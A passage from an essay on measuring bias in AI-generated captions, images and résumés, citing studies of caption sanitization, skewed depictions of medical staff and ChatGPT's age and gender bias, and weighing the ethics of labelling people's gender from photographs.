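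Herlihy and colleagues use the term *sanitization* for cases in which a model describes a harmful or disturbing input in positive terms. When they asked GPT-4o for an uplifting caption for a photograph of litter and used syringes, it wrote about keeping communities "clean and green" and didn't mention the syringes. A wartime poster contained the words "Colored man is no slacker", but the caption described only a couple sharing a tender moment among soldiers, leaving out what the poster conveys about race. A filter that searches captions for offensive words would pass both, so the researchers warn against checking an output without its input.

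These examples show that the failures are possible but not how common they are, because the paper reports no rates and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Herlihy and colleagues recommend that designers keep a non-generative system as a fallback.

*Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (2026) examines a larger set of pictures, in which four image generators depicted medical staff. Up to 90% of the people in leadership roles were men. For anaesthesia technicians, Leonardo's pictures showed 95% women, while DALL-E's showed 86% men. A recommender that illustrates jobs with generated pictures could therefore switch from showing mostly women in a job to showing mostly men if it changed image generators.

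Counting words has similar limits to counting faces, because similar totals can hide differences in which words are used. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) examines text that language models wrote about women and men in care. One model, BART, used a similar number of mental health terms for women (1,608) and men (1,704), but it used "emotional" and "unwise" more for women, and "anxious" and "agitated" more for men.

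A perturbation test can separate the effect of gender from other differences. As Nature Asia reported, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, changing the applicants' names. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When asked to evaluate the résumés, it gave higher ratings to older men. If a hiring site used such a model to write summaries and rank candidates, the way the model portrayed candidates could directly affect how it allocated exposure among them.

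### The objection to labelling people

To calculate the share of women on a page, someone has to decide which of the people on it are women. Guessing from appearance risks misgendering people and treating gender as a fixed, visible trait, so a metric meant to reveal misrepresentation could add to it. Katzman and colleagues add that such labels can make people more vulnerable to surveillance, violence or the loss of a job.

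Non-binary people are missing from the main results of both image-search studies. Kay and colleagues let labellers choose only between men and women, because the labour statistics used only those two categories. Guilbeault and colleagues offered "non-binary" as an option but left out the 2% of judgements that used it. A page of search results could therefore exclude non-binary people without affecting its score.

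Labellers can also introduce the stereotypes being studied into the labels. Kay and colleagues had to drop "firefighter" because many of its pictures were dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers marked as men. They also decided against asking labellers which person in a picture was the hairdresser, because the answers might depend on the gender they expected a hairdresser to be.

Guilbeault and colleagues reply that they measure the gender viewers perceive, not how the people in the pictures identify. This is a good answer for a study of stereotypes, because a page of ten executives who look like men to most visitors can reinforce the expectation that executives are men, however those ten people identify. All three labellers agreed on 91% of the images, so perceptions were fairly consistent. The answer is weaker when researchers compare the pictures with a census, which doesn't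 rely on strangers judging gender from photographs. To check that their results didn't depend on perception, Guilbeault and colleagues repeated the analysis with 511,946 pictures of celebrities, using each person's self-identified gender, and found the same pattern.

Katzman and colleagues point out that a site can't remove images that demean women without first identifying those images, usually with another computer vision system. Likewise, a site that refuses to label the people in its pictures can't find out that all the executives shown are men. A site can limit the risk of labelling people by labelling only a sample for an audit, reporting totals for each page and deleting the individual labels. A system that diversifies every page has to classify pictures continuously, so it needs a stronger justification. Labelling a visible feature, such as skin tone, also requires fewer assumptions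 about a person than assigning a race.

None of these replies works well for groups whose members can't be reliably identified by sight. Software that counts disabled people in photographs will find wheelchair users and miss most people with chronic pain or hearing loss. If a site used that count as a target, it could improve its score by showing more wheelchair users, and so reinforce a narrow idea of what disability looks like. For such groups, the site would have to ask the people in the pictures how they want to be described, or accept that it can't measure the group's share.
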